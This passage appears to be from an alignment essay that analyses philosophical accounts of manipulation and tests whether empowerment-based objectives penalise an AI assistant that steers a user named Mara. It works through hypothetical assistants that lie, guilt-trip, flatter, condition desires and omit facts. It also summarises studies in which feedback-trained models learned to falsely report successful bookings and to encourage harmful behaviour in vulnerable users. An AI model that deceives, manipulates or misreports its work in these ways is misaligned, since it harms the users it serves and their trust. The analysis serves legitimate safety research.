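The main advantage of this account is that it distinguishes counsel from manipulation by the direction in which the influencer pushes, whatever method he uses. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its due weight is not manipulating the listener, and neither is a therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs. The assistant moves Mara's beliefs towards what is true and relevant when it tells her about the jobs, and away from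 it when it invents the friends.

Noggle uses the influencer's ideals as the standard, rather than objective ideals or those of the person being influenced, for two reasons. First, lying also depends on what the speaker believes, since someone who asserts what he thinks is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Second, a rule against manipulation is of little use if people can't tell when they are breaking it. On this standard, a racist who sincerely thinks that others ought to share his fears doesn't manipulate them when he stirs those fears up. Noggle accepts this, but adds that what the racist does may be worse than manipulation. He takes the same view of an advertiser who believes his own advertisements.

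This is defensible for people, who mostly agree about when a belief or an emotion is appropriate, but it is much harder to accept for machines. If an assistant took it to be ideal for Mara to want whichever course leaves her with the most jobs, it could condition her to want bookkeeping without manipulating her in Noggle's sense. Lying to her about the course would still count as manipulation. It is also unclear whether a machine can take anything to be ideal for a person.

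Other critics object that the account requires too specific an intention. Manipulators typically want someone to do something, and any false belief or misplaced emotion they cause is a side effect. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives the example of a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will choose the healthier items. He wants them to eat well and doesn't intend to make them reason badly. Gorin similarly objects that Noggle overlooks manipulators who think they are steering a person towards what she has good reason to do.

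It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be intentional. According to Jongepier and Klenk, the philosopher Marcia Baron observed that it would be odd to apologize for manipulating someone unintentionally. Yet many people who sulk get their way without planning to, and that may be manipulation too.

### Manipulation as causing a mistake

Pressure is also a problem for the trickery account. Klenk imagines a man who tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he cooked. Most people would call this manipulation, but he doesn't seem to be trying to give her a false belief or an inappropriate desire.

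Noggle defends the Mistake Account in his book *Manipulation* (2025). On this account, manipulation works by getting a person to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is adopting a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and in pressure it is akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A patient who still thinks on balance that he should refuse the drug, but takes it because he can't face the doctor's displeasure, has made this second mistake even if all his beliefs are true.

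This unifies the two kinds if pressure works through akrasia. In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Noggle writes that it remains to be seen whether this claim will convince people, and he cites Cohen's doubts. But pressure often gives people good reasons to yield, as Jongepier and Klenk note in discussing norm-based accounts. A parent who buys the phone after a week of nagging may have correctly judged that peace and quiet is worth the money. In that case the parent made no mistake, even though the nagging worked as the teenager intended. Noggle could call this a bargain rather than manipulation, but if he reclassified many cases this way, the second half of his account would have little left to explain.

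The argument is still going on. Noggle restates his view in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), written for a debate with Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. De Marco and Davies, who edited the special issue, introduce the debate in *Manipulation* (2026).

### Good reasons and careless influence

Gorin argues that even giving someone good reasons can be manipulative. Suppose a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good, so he never tells the lie. If you later read about the plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you for two months, even though everything he told you was true and useful. Gorin explains this by saying that a manipulator cares whether a reason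 will work, not whether it is a good one, so he uses good reasons when they work best.

Gorin's second example is less convincing. A presidential candidate cares only about global warming, but wins office by arguing well for whatever other policies are most popular. She then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were the right ones. Even so, the voters didn't know a fact about her plans that mattered to them, so an account that counts omissions, such as Noggle's, can explain what went wrong.

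The journal case is harder to explain away. By the end of the two months, you trusted the man because he had set out to make you trust him. His advice had already changed you, so it was more than preparation for a manipulation that never took place, unlike buying a crowbar for a burglary that is never committed.

Klenk takes up the idea that manipulators care only about what works. On his account, they are careless about whether their method *reveals reasons*. A method reveals reasons if it makes the person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognizes those reasons. It doesn't have to be an argument, since a picture or a display of emotion can also do this. Klenk requires two things of an influence that is not manipulative:

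- If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The method, if chosen, would reveal reasons to the person.

The first condition matters most. The man with the journal fails it because he would have switched to flattery if that had been a better way to win your trust. The cafeteria manager fails it too, and so does someone who sulks without any plan. A person can meet the condition without being altruistic. Klenk's example is a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer doesn't have to care about the passers-by, as long as the poster is there to show them reasons.

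The main worry about this account is that it covers too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview chooses the clothes for their effect, and few people would call that manipulation. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and that lovers manipulate each other. He replies that manipulation is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion. Jongepier and Klenk concede that this may take the word rather far from its ordinary use.

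The conditions also need careful wording. Read literally, they count an honest adviser as a manipulator if the adviser's explanation happens to confuse people. Klenk writes elsewhere in the paper that what matters is trying to pick a method that reveals reasons, and by that standard the honest adviser would not be a manipulator.

An assistant that picks each message to maximize a score is careless in Klenk's sense, even when it tells the truth, unless revealing reasons helps raise the score.

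### What happens to the person

One could also define manipulation by its effect on the person, ignoring the influencer. Harm doesn't single out manipulation because, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, coercion harms people too, and flattery early in a romance may harm nobody. Loss of autonomy doesn't single it out either, because people can lose autonomy in many other ways. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that it takes empirical testing to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy at all.

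Philosophers have a more precise concept, adaptive preferences, which a person unconsciously adjusts to fit the options available. The standard example, which Jon Elster took from a fable, is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought this unconscious adjustment undermines autonomy. He contrasted it with character planning, in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to suit them.

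Suppose the pottery class is full. If Mara loses interest in pottery that evening and sincerely believes it never appealed to her much, she is like the fox. If instead she decides to sit in on a bookkeeping class to see whether she can come to like it, she is planning her character. In both cases she ends up wanting bookkeeping because pottery was full, so what is the difference?

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three possible answers in Elster's work and rejects them all:

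- *Only adaptation is "purely causal".* But character planning has causes too.
- *Adaptation is unconscious.* But so are the processes that make us want food and sleep, and nobody thinks that these threaten our autonomy.
- *In character planning, a person's wants about her own wants do the shaping.* But such higher-level wants may themselves be adaptive. A woman who grew up in a chauvinistic society may have a strong wish to have only obedient desires, because society offered her little else.

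Colburn's own answer is that the explanation of an adaptive preference is *necessarily* hidden from the person who has it, because if she knew about it, it would no longer be the explanation. The fox can't think "I believe the grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and still believe they are sour. Mara, by contrast, can fully explain why she is trying to like bookkeeping and keep trying.

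The same test applies when the influence comes from someone else. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience members come to want ice cream, and would say they want it because it is delicious. If they find out about the advertisements, some may still want it, but the explanation has changed. Either they have their own reasons for wanting it, or the desire has become a craving they would rather not have.

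Hidden methods can be harmless on this view if the person chose them openly. Colburn allows that someone who has failed to change her own preferences might ask an expert in covert persuasion to change them for her. If Mara asked her assistant to make her enthusiastic about bookkeeping by any means, she would know that she had decided to be influenced, even if the methods were hidden from her.

Colburn's test doesn't require anyone to have an intention, so it can be applied to a machine whose aims are obscure. It also draws attention to influence that doesn't look like persuasion. If an assistant controls which courses *seem* available, Mara's preferences can adjust by themselves. But the test can't be a complete account of manipulation, because Mara may know exactly how a guilt trip works and still give in to it. Colburn claims only that a person's commitments must be free of covert influence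 to count as independent, and leaves open whether that is enough.

### Six ways to get Mara into bookkeeping

In each of these cases, Mara leans towards pottery and ends up in bookkeeping.

1. *Swapped descriptions.* The buttons show only course numbers, so Mara relies on the assistant to tell her which course is which. It swaps the descriptions of pottery and bookkeeping, and she clicks on what she thinks is pottery.
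2. *Guilt trip.* The assistant tells her that it would be ungrateful to choose pottery after all its work on finding her a bookkeeping course. She sees what it is doing and doesn't think she owes it anything, but she feels guilty and gives in.
3. *One-sided facts.* Everything the assistant tells her is true, but it mentions only the advantages of bookkeeping and the drawbacks of pottery.
4. *Flattery.* For months the assistant has praised her judgement whenever she followed its suggestions, whether or not she deserved it. She has stopped checking them, and follows tonight's.
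5. *Implanted desire.* For weeks the assistant has played music she loves whenever bookkeeping came up. She now wants to study it, although she has learned nothing new about it.
6. *Sound advice.* The assistant tells her about the eight jobs that bookkeeping leads to and about the duller parts of the course, and she changes her mind.

The verdicts below apply these philosophers' definitions to Mara's case, which none of them wrote about. "Subversion" means stopping her reasoning from serving her own ends. "Covert preference" refers to Colburn's test, applied to her wish to take a course.

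| | Subversion (mechanism) | Hidden influence (mechanism) | Pressure (mechanism) | Trickery (aim) | Careless influence (aim) | Covert preference (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped descriptions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guilt trip | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the assistant thinks guilt is uncalled for | Yes | No |
| One-sided facts | Yes | Yes, if she can't easily find the rest | No | Yes, if it thinks the missing facts are relevant | Yes | Probably |
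| Flattery | Probably | Yes, if she doesn't see its purpose | No | Yes, if it thinks the praise is undeserved | Yes | Probably |
| Implanted desire | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless it thinks the desire is ideal for her | Yes | Yes |
| Sound advice | No | No | No | No | Depends on why it chose advice | No |

The Mistake Account gives much the same verdicts as the trickery account, but it adds a reason to count the guilt trip as manipulation, because Mara acts against her own judgement.

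Even the swapped descriptions are not a clear case of manipulation. Noggle treats lying as a form of manipulation, but Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, notes a significant lack of agreement on what either "manipulation" or "deception" means. The swap isn't manipulation by Colburn's test, because Mara wants pottery throughout, for her own reasons, and is wrong only about which button leads to it. It separates her choice from its usual result, whereas the lie about the invented friends changed which course she wanted.

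The one-sided facts are a difficult case because every adviser has to leave things out. If Mara has a minute to spare, the assistant can't tell her everything about four courses. Noggle's test is sensible here: whether the assistant left out something it considered relevant. But we can't apply the test without knowing what the assistant considered relevant, and we can't learn that from a transcript of the conversation.

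In the flattery case, the damage is spread over months. No single compliment steers Mara towards bookkeeping, and an observer who looked only at tonight's conversation might just see a suggestion that she accepted. The case is close to Gorin's example of the man with the journal, except that the assistant eventually uses the trust it has built up.

Sound advice is the only case that most of the accounts completely rule out as manipulation. On Klenk's account, whether it is manipulation depends on what the assistant would otherwise have done. Suppose one assistant told Mara about the jobs because this would help her to see her reasons, and another told her in the same words because it predicted that this was the quickest way to get her to click. Under this account, only the second manipulated her. Her options, her beliefs and her choice that evening are the same in both cases, so a measure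 computed from those alone would give both assistants the same score.

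## Check whether the measure falls when a person is manipulated

If manipulating a person always lowered the measure, an assistant trying to raise it would have to avoid manipulation. The six ways of getting Mara into bookkeeping and the original lie about her friends can be used to test whether it does. Suppose Mara begins the evening undecided, equally likely to want any of the four courses, and the website always does what she clicks. Channel capacity, effective empowerment and goal-attainment power are then 2 bits each.

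### The cases in numbers

The table shows each measure, calculated for this reference, after the assistant has spoken to Mara. Each list of four numbers is in the order Spanish, pottery, bookkeeping, first aid. The only goals are the four courses, there is no discounting, and ζ, the exponent that expresses a preference for reliability, is 2. In every case except the swapped descriptions, the influence is strong enough that Mara ends up in bookkeeping 97 times in 100.

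| What the assistant does | How often she ends up in each course | Chance of getting each course if she wanted it | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 | 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 | log₂ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 |
| Swaps two descriptions | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 | 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 | log₂ (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 1 |
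| Guilt trip, or flattery that makes her defer | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.04, 1, 0.04 | log₂ 4 = 2 | 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.24 | log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.04²) = 0.01 |
| Implanted desire, invented friends, one-sided facts or sound advice | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 | 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.24 | log₂ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 |

Channel capacity never changes, because it depends only on what the buttons do, and nothing the assistant tells Mara alters that.

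Effective empowerment is easy to calculate here because her click settles the outcome. The mutual information is therefore the entropy of her choice, which is the average number of bits an observer gains on learning which course she chose. Bookkeeping was almost certain, so learning that she chose it gives only 0.044 bits. A surprising choice such as Spanish gives 6.64 bits, but she makes it only one evening in a hundred.

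When the assistant swaps the descriptions, Mara gets bookkeeping if she wants pottery and pottery if she wants bookkeeping. She can now attain only two of her four goals, so her goal-attainment power drops to 1 bit. Her effective empowerment stays at 2 bits, because an observer who knows where each button leads learns as much from her click as before. If the assistant shuffled all four descriptions so that every one was wrong, she would never get the course she wanted, but her effective empowerment would still be 2 bits. Her goal-attainment power would be the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity. It would be 0 bits if the list also contained a goal she had already attained, as Heitzig and Potham normally require.

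The guilt trip doesn't change what Mara wants, but when she wants one of the other three courses, she gives in 96 times in 100. Her goal-attainment power falls almost to zero if the assistant's model of her includes this tendency to give in. In a model where she always clicks on what she wants, the score stays at 2 bits.

The last row is the biggest problem for anyone who hopes to use these measures as a safeguard, because it groups sound advice with three influences that most accounts would call manipulation. Effective empowerment falls by 1.76 bits if the assistant has spent weeks playing music whenever bookkeeping came up, and by exactly the same amount if the assistant tells her about the eight jobs and she makes up her mind. A designer who treated this fall as a sign of manipulation would have to count every successful explanation as manipulation.

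Effective empowerment may not even fall when Mara's choice narrows. Suppose the assistant picks one of the four courses at random and implants a desire for it. Over many such evenings, Mara ends up in each course a quarter of the time. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines the measure relative to the current state, so the result depends on what the state includes. The score is 0.24 bits if the state includes the conversation; otherwise it is 2 bits, the same as if nobody had influenced her.

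### Corrupting the pursuit of a goal and replacing the goal

These results follow from what goes into each formula. Mara's behaviour depends both on which goals she is likely to hold and on what she would do in pursuit of each:

chance of a click = sum over goals of (chance she holds the goal) × (chance of that click if she holds it)

The implanted desire changes how likely she is to hold each goal. The swapped descriptions and the guilt trip change what she clicks on to pursue her goals, but not the goals themselves.

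Goal-attainment power uses only the chance of each click given each goal, so it can fall when someone corrupts a person's pursuit of a goal but stays the same when someone replaces the goal. Effective empowerment uses the overall chance of each click, so it falls when her behaviour narrows, whatever the reason. Channel capacity uses no information about her behaviour, so neither kind of manipulation changes it.

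None of this depends on the particular numbers. An assistant could replace every goal a person has without changing her goal-attainment power, as long as she would pursue any given goal as competently as before.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, draws a similar distinction for an adviser that can only talk. A person may come to follow the advice automatically, so that she keeps her goals but can no longer act freely on them. The relationship may also change what she wants while leaving her free to act. Oberman models only the growth of automatic compliance and leaves changes in what she wants to future work.

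Political theorists have long treated the shaping of wants as a kind of power. Oberman lists three classic accounts of power. Robert Dahl defined it as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options from being considered, and Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, which is hard to detect because the people affected have no complaint. Heitzig and Potham cite Lukes for the idea that attaining goals is a key part of power, but their measure doesn't register the power to shape what people want.

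Byrnes (2022) raises the same problem on a larger scale in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, part of a debate with Cannell, who wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Byrnes imagines an AI that sets up a system of contracts to handle cooperation between people and removes their feelings of trust and friendship. People might be able to do more than before, but Byrnes would still want those feelings to survive.

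Cannell replies that any workable scheme needs a conservative model of the "humanity" the AI empowers, one that prevents the AI from changing people too much. Without such a model, Cannell argues, an AI could absorb people into itself and count its own power as theirs. This answer is sensible, but it does not fix the measure, because the protection comes from a separate rule about which changes a person can undergo and still count as the same person. Writing that rule requires some idea of what the person wants now, which the measure was meant to make unnecessary.

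It can also be hard to tell in practice whether manipulation has corrupted a person's pursuit of a goal or replaced the goal itself. After months of flattery, Mara may still want pottery but defer to the assistant, or she may have come to want whatever it suggests. Her goal-attainment power is 0.01 bits if she defers and 2 bits if her wants have changed. She clicks on bookkeeping 97 times in 100 in both cases, so we can't tell from her clicks which description is right. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing people's goals for this reason, but the score here depends on a similar judgement.

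### Changing what the measure counts

A defender of goal-attainment power could object that four courses make a very short list of goals. With a longer list, the measure can fall when the assistant lies about Mara's friends. Suppose the list also includes "be in a course with a friend", and a friend of Mara's has enrolled in first aid. If the assistant tells her this, her goal-attainment power is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If it falsely tells her that her friends are in bookkeeping, she looks for them in the wrong class, that goal fails, and her power drops to 2 bits.

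The lie lowers the measure only because the truth could have helped her find company. If none of her friends had enrolled in a course, she could not have found company in any of them, and the lie would not have lowered the measure. Yet she would have at least as much to complain about, since the assistant would have sent her looking for company that wasn't there.

The measure can even rise when the assistant deceives Mara. Suppose the pottery class runs only if Mara and a neighbour both enrol, and each will enrol only if sure that the other will. At first Mara can attain only the other three courses, so her power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The assistant falsely tells each of them that the other has already signed up. Both enrol, the class runs, and Mara's power rises to 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect this sort of behaviour when accurate beliefs about other people would make goals harder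 to attain. They are not sure that it is undesirable, since the assistant would do it only to increase people's power overall. But they suggest that a designer could penalise the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the assistant's model predicts. This would discourage the lies about enrolment but not the weeks of music.

The list could include goals about influence itself, such as "nobody has conditioned me". Heitzig and Potham's framework allows this because a state can include a record of what the assistant has done. But one of their axioms, neutrality, makes the score depend on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. If the list also contains "someone has conditioned me", then conditioning Mara makes one goal impossible and attains the other, so the sum and her power stay the same. For her power to fall, the designer would have to leave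 the second goal off the list or give it less weight. That might be reasonable, but the objection to conditioning would then come from the designer, not from the idea of capacity.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a different change. It argues that empowerment "cannot be evaluated solely over external states", because an assistant also influences how a person's beliefs and preferences develop. An assistant that is unsure what someone really wants should avoid locking in a path that leaves her less able to revise her beliefs and values.

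Suppose the measure also counts the wants Mara could still come to have. If the implanted desire has permanently fixed her on bookkeeping, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of room to change her mind. If she could still come to want any of the four courses, she has 2 bits. This can sometimes distinguish conviction from conditioning. If Mara chose bookkeeping for the jobs, she would reconsider if the jobs disappeared, but she might not if she had been conditioned to want it.

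However, Mara's wants would also remain changeable if the assistant could implant a new desire in her whenever it liked. To exclude this case, the measure would have to count only the changes that Mara can bring about herself. Somebody would then have to decide, for example, whether a change of mind is her own when it results from something the assistant told her. Deciding that requires an account of manipulation, which the measure was supposed to replace.

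*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, defines it more directly. An interaction is disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate or moves her value judgements or actions away from her own values. The definition allows for technology that changes people's behaviour without disempowering them. By this standard, the invented friends and the swapped descriptions make Mara's beliefs less accurate, the guilt trip moves her action away from her values, and sound advice does neither. The implanted desire is harder to classify because the definition concerns lasting principles rather than passing preferences, and a taste for bookkeeping may not count as a lasting principle.

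These verdicts are much closer to common sense than those in the table. But reaching them requires knowing what is true and what Mara values, and a capacity-based objective was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### The way an assistant picks its messages

Some accounts of manipulation place the fault in the influencer's aim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes examining the system's incentives, its intent, whether the influence is covert and whether it causes harm. Incentives and intent are facts about the assistant, so measuring Mara's abilities better would not reveal them.

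Two of the measures do take the assistant into account. Effective empowerment depends on how both parties behave, and goal-attainment power depends on what the assistant will do next. If the assistant is going to swap Mara's descriptions next month, her chance of attaining next month's goals is already lower today. The formulas therefore include the messages the assistant will send, but not why it sends them or what it would have sent in situations that never arise. Gorin's man with the journal gave two months of honest advice to prepare for a lie he never told, and his plan would not affect either measure.

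Klenk's account, on which manipulation is influence that is careless about revealing reasons, depends on these omitted facts. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, restates the account in terms of function rather than intention, so it can apply to a machine without intentions. Influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which selects videos to achieve a particular goal, regardless of whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

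An empowerment maximizer chooses its messages in a similar way. Suppose, as before, that bookkeeping would leave Mara with 3 bits of choice among jobs and any other course with 1 bit. The assistant predicts that telling her about the jobs has a 90% chance of getting her into bookkeeping, and that inventing friends has an 80% chance. Telling the truth has an expected score of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8 bits, and lying scores 2.6, so the assistant tells the truth. On another evening she is too tired to follow the explanation, and the truth has only a 60% chance of working. Telling the truth then scores 2.2 bits, less than the 2.6 for lying, so the assistant lies.

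Under the first of Klenk's two conditions, the assistant manipulates Mara on both evenings. Any message with the same effect on her enrolment would have scored the same, so the assistant would have kept its method even if that method had failed to reveal reasons.

An assistant that maximizes goal-attainment power has a somewhat better defence. Accurate descriptions of the courses raise its score because they let Mara act on whatever reasons she has, so giving them comes close to choosing a method because it reveals reasons. But it would also tell her the lie about the neighbour, because believing it helps her get what she wants. Accuracy matters to its score only as far as it helps her attain her goals, and Klenk holds that manipulators also reveal reasons when doing so works.

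If this is manipulation, it is very common. An assistant that picks messages to win approval or to satisfy Mara's preferences would also be manipulating her, unless its objective rewarded revealing reasons for its own sake. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. The charge of manipulation is therefore a poor reason to prefer one of these objectives over another, though it may justify worrying about all of them.

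### Whether honest messages can do harm

One could reply that a true and useful message is harmless, however it was selected. On this view, if Mara learns about the eight jobs, checks the facts and changes her mind, it shouldn't matter to her that the assistant used a score to choose the message. Klenk's marketer example gives this some support, because the poster about the medicine helps its readers whatever the marketer thinks of them. Klenk also doesn't regard all manipulation as wrong, so one can call the assistant's advice manipulative and still deny that it harmed Mara.

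The reply is persuasive when the message includes everything relevant, but weaker when the assistant chooses which truths to tell. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who favours abortion rights and is discussing abortion with Bob. She deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view, because she believes they would mislead him. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely thinks her conclusion is right.

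Breakey argues that Anna still wrongs Bob. Bob agreed to a discussion in which he could weigh the evidence, and she has weighed part of it for him without telling him. Her strategy fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test" because it would not work if Bob knew about it and had to consent.

The assistant doesn't exactly meet Breakey's conditions for this kind of manipulation. Anna holds back the facts because she thinks they would lead Bob into error, while the assistant might leave out the duller parts of bookkeeping just because mentioning them lowers the score. That hardly makes the omission more acceptable, and Breakey allows that an argument can be wrongful without meeting all the conditions.

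Not every omission is wrong, however. Someone with little time may mention only the most important points, and people generally expect a salesperson to present only one side. Mara probably expects an assistant to be more even-handed. If it told her that it selects facts to keep her future options wide, she would at least know to look elsewhere for the rest. Telling her wouldn't make the selection fair, but it would remove much of the complaint about consent.

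Every adviser has to leave something out, but this doesn't excuse manipulative omissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate nutrition labels may push people towards choosing food for health rather than taste. It answers the argument that influence is inevitable with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, Mara's assistant can't tell her everything, but that doesn't justify choosing the omissions that will get her into bookkeeping.

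Even if a message is complete and honest, the designer still has to decide whether to approve the rule that selected it. With the numbers above, an assistant following this rule tells Mara the truth when she is alert but invents friends when she is tired. She may have no complaint about the first evening, but she would be wrong to take it as evidence that the assistant is honest. How often it would lie depends on how often a lie scores higher than the truth.

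## Look for ways the objective rewards steering

None of the three measures reliably falls when someone manipulates Mara, so an assistant may lose nothing by lying to her. But a capacity-based objective also seems to give it less reason to manipulate her than the main rival, a preference-satisfying objective, would. A preference-satisfying objective gives an assistant a motive to change what people want, because some wants are easier to satisfy than others. A capacity-based objective ignores what people want, which seems to remove that motive.

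### Making wants cheap to satisfy

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example of how training can reward steering. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it constantly encourages her to eat well. So it soothes her worries and helps her order fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied.

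In their second example, a system can at each step either expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing. Bob as he is now rates exposure at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and exposure scores whatever Bob rates it at that step. Three steps of exposure then score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and ten steps score 800. Over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring plan is to convert him.

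The designer could score every step by Bob's initial preferences instead. The system would then leave him alone, but if he had started out as a believer, it would keep him a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whether a person's earlier or later preferences count. Each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the assistant often does nothing.

Channel capacity avoids this choice. If Bob can pick from four videos at each step, both before and after his conversion, his channel capacity stays at 2 bits and the assistant gains nothing by converting him. The same is true of goal-attainment power, provided that he pursues any given goal as well after his conversion as before.

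There is also experimental evidence that rewarding approval leads to manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. It talked to simulated users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings then served as training data, and the researchers repeated this cycle several times. They used four kinds of conversation, divided into 28 settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts:

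- *Therapy.* Users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- *Booking.* The booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- *Politics.* The model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

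These behaviours appeared within a few training rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers also made only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model learned to recognize those users from cues in their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, treating the rest appropriately.

Mixing in safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training material. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

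The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. In the advice setting, for example, users who chose the harmful action always enjoyed it. The study shows that training can find and exploit this kind of weakness, but it doesn't measure how common the weakness is.

The booking case shows why an objective that ignores approval could be safer. Talking someone out of a trip makes her mind the failed booking less, which protects the assistant's rating. But it doesn't make her any more able to travel, so an objective based on what she is able to do doesn't reward it.

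### Keeping options or committing

However, an objective that ignores what Mara wants can still reward some of her choices more than others. Her choices today affect what she can do tomorrow, which the assistant is also trying to maximize.

Suppose Mara has until tonight to sign up for a year-long pottery course. If she does, her only choice tomorrow is between the morning and evening groups, which is 1 bit of capacity. If she doesn't, she can choose among eight short courses, which is 3 bits. She has a 70 per cent chance of signing up, but the assistant can send a message that reduces this to 10 per cent. The assistant values tomorrow's capacity at 0.9 times today's.

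| | Capacity today | Expected capacity tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 2.44 |
| Message | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 | 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52 |

Today's capacity is 1 bit in both rows because Mara can still sign up or not. The message is worth 1.08 bits to the assistant, all of it from tomorrow. In general:

gain = discount × change in the chance of a choice × difference in later capacity

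Here, that is 0.9 × 0.6 × 2. If the difference between signing up and waiting lasted ten days instead of one, the gain would be about 7 bits.

Channel capacity doesn't depend on how Mara is likely to choose, but an assistant that plans ahead has to predict her choice to know what her capacity will be tomorrow. Her preferences therefore matter to the assistant as causes of her behaviour, and it would gain from changing them whenever they lead her towards a state with fewer options.

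The message could be an accurate reminder that the pottery course would rule out the other eight, or an invented rumour that the pottery teacher is leaving. If both had the same effect on Mara's choice, they would score the same. A large enough penalty on influence would cancel the gain, but the designer would have to add it.

The assistant gains less under effective empowerment. Today's score falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits because Mara's choice has become more predictable. If she would choose evenly among whatever is open tomorrow, the gain of 1.08 bits outweighs this loss, leaving a net gain of 0.67 bits.

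An assistant that maximizes empowerment would have reason to push Mara to commit to bookkeeping if that led to more jobs, and no reason to steer her if all her choices led to the same capacity. But people often give up options to commit to something for its own sake, and the assistant would have reason to discourage those decisions.

### Whether wealth makes steering unnecessary

Byrnes raised the objection about an AI that spends Monday brainwashing someone to be hungrier for power. The objection comes from a comment that he quotes elsewhere as his own, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. Cannell replied that generating the wealth directly would work better.

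That is a good answer if the assistant must choose between the two plans and brainwashing takes all of Monday. But a message to Mara takes seconds, and the assistant can send it while doing everything else. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* itself calls this kind of influence "fairly low hanging fruit".

Wealth can also make steering more valuable. Suppose the assistant earns Mara enough money to have 32 options tomorrow, or 5 bits, but signing up for pottery would use up the money and leave her with 1 bit. The message is now worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.16 bits, twice as much as before. If the money instead quadrupled her options whatever she chose, the message would still be worth 1.08 bits. The motive to steer her disappears only if the assistant can make up for whatever she gives up, so that pottery doesn't reduce her capacity at all. A sufficiently capable AI might make up for the money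 she spends, but it is harder to see how it could make up for a year of her evenings.

Byrnes argues that if an AI's goal is always for people to have more power later, then people who "cash in" that power for love, beauty or fun would work against the goal. Even the desire to do so would work against it, so the AI might remove such desires long before anyone could act on them.

The first of Cannell's two replies is to choose a date. An AI that maximizes people's empowerment in 2048 has no reason to influence how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem he raised, but it doesn't remove the motive in Mara's case. If the date is tomorrow, the assistant still has every reason to keep her from signing up tonight. From the day after tomorrow, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to restore any wants it has changed.

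The second reply is to use empowerment only for the long term and have the AI learn what people value in the short term. This would let Mara have her pottery course if the AI learned how much she valued it. But the short-term part of the objective would then reward satisfying her preferences, so it could also reward making her wants easier to satisfy, as in Alice's case. The short-term and long-term motives might partly offset each other, but nothing guarantees that they would cancel out.

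### The lander that wouldn't land

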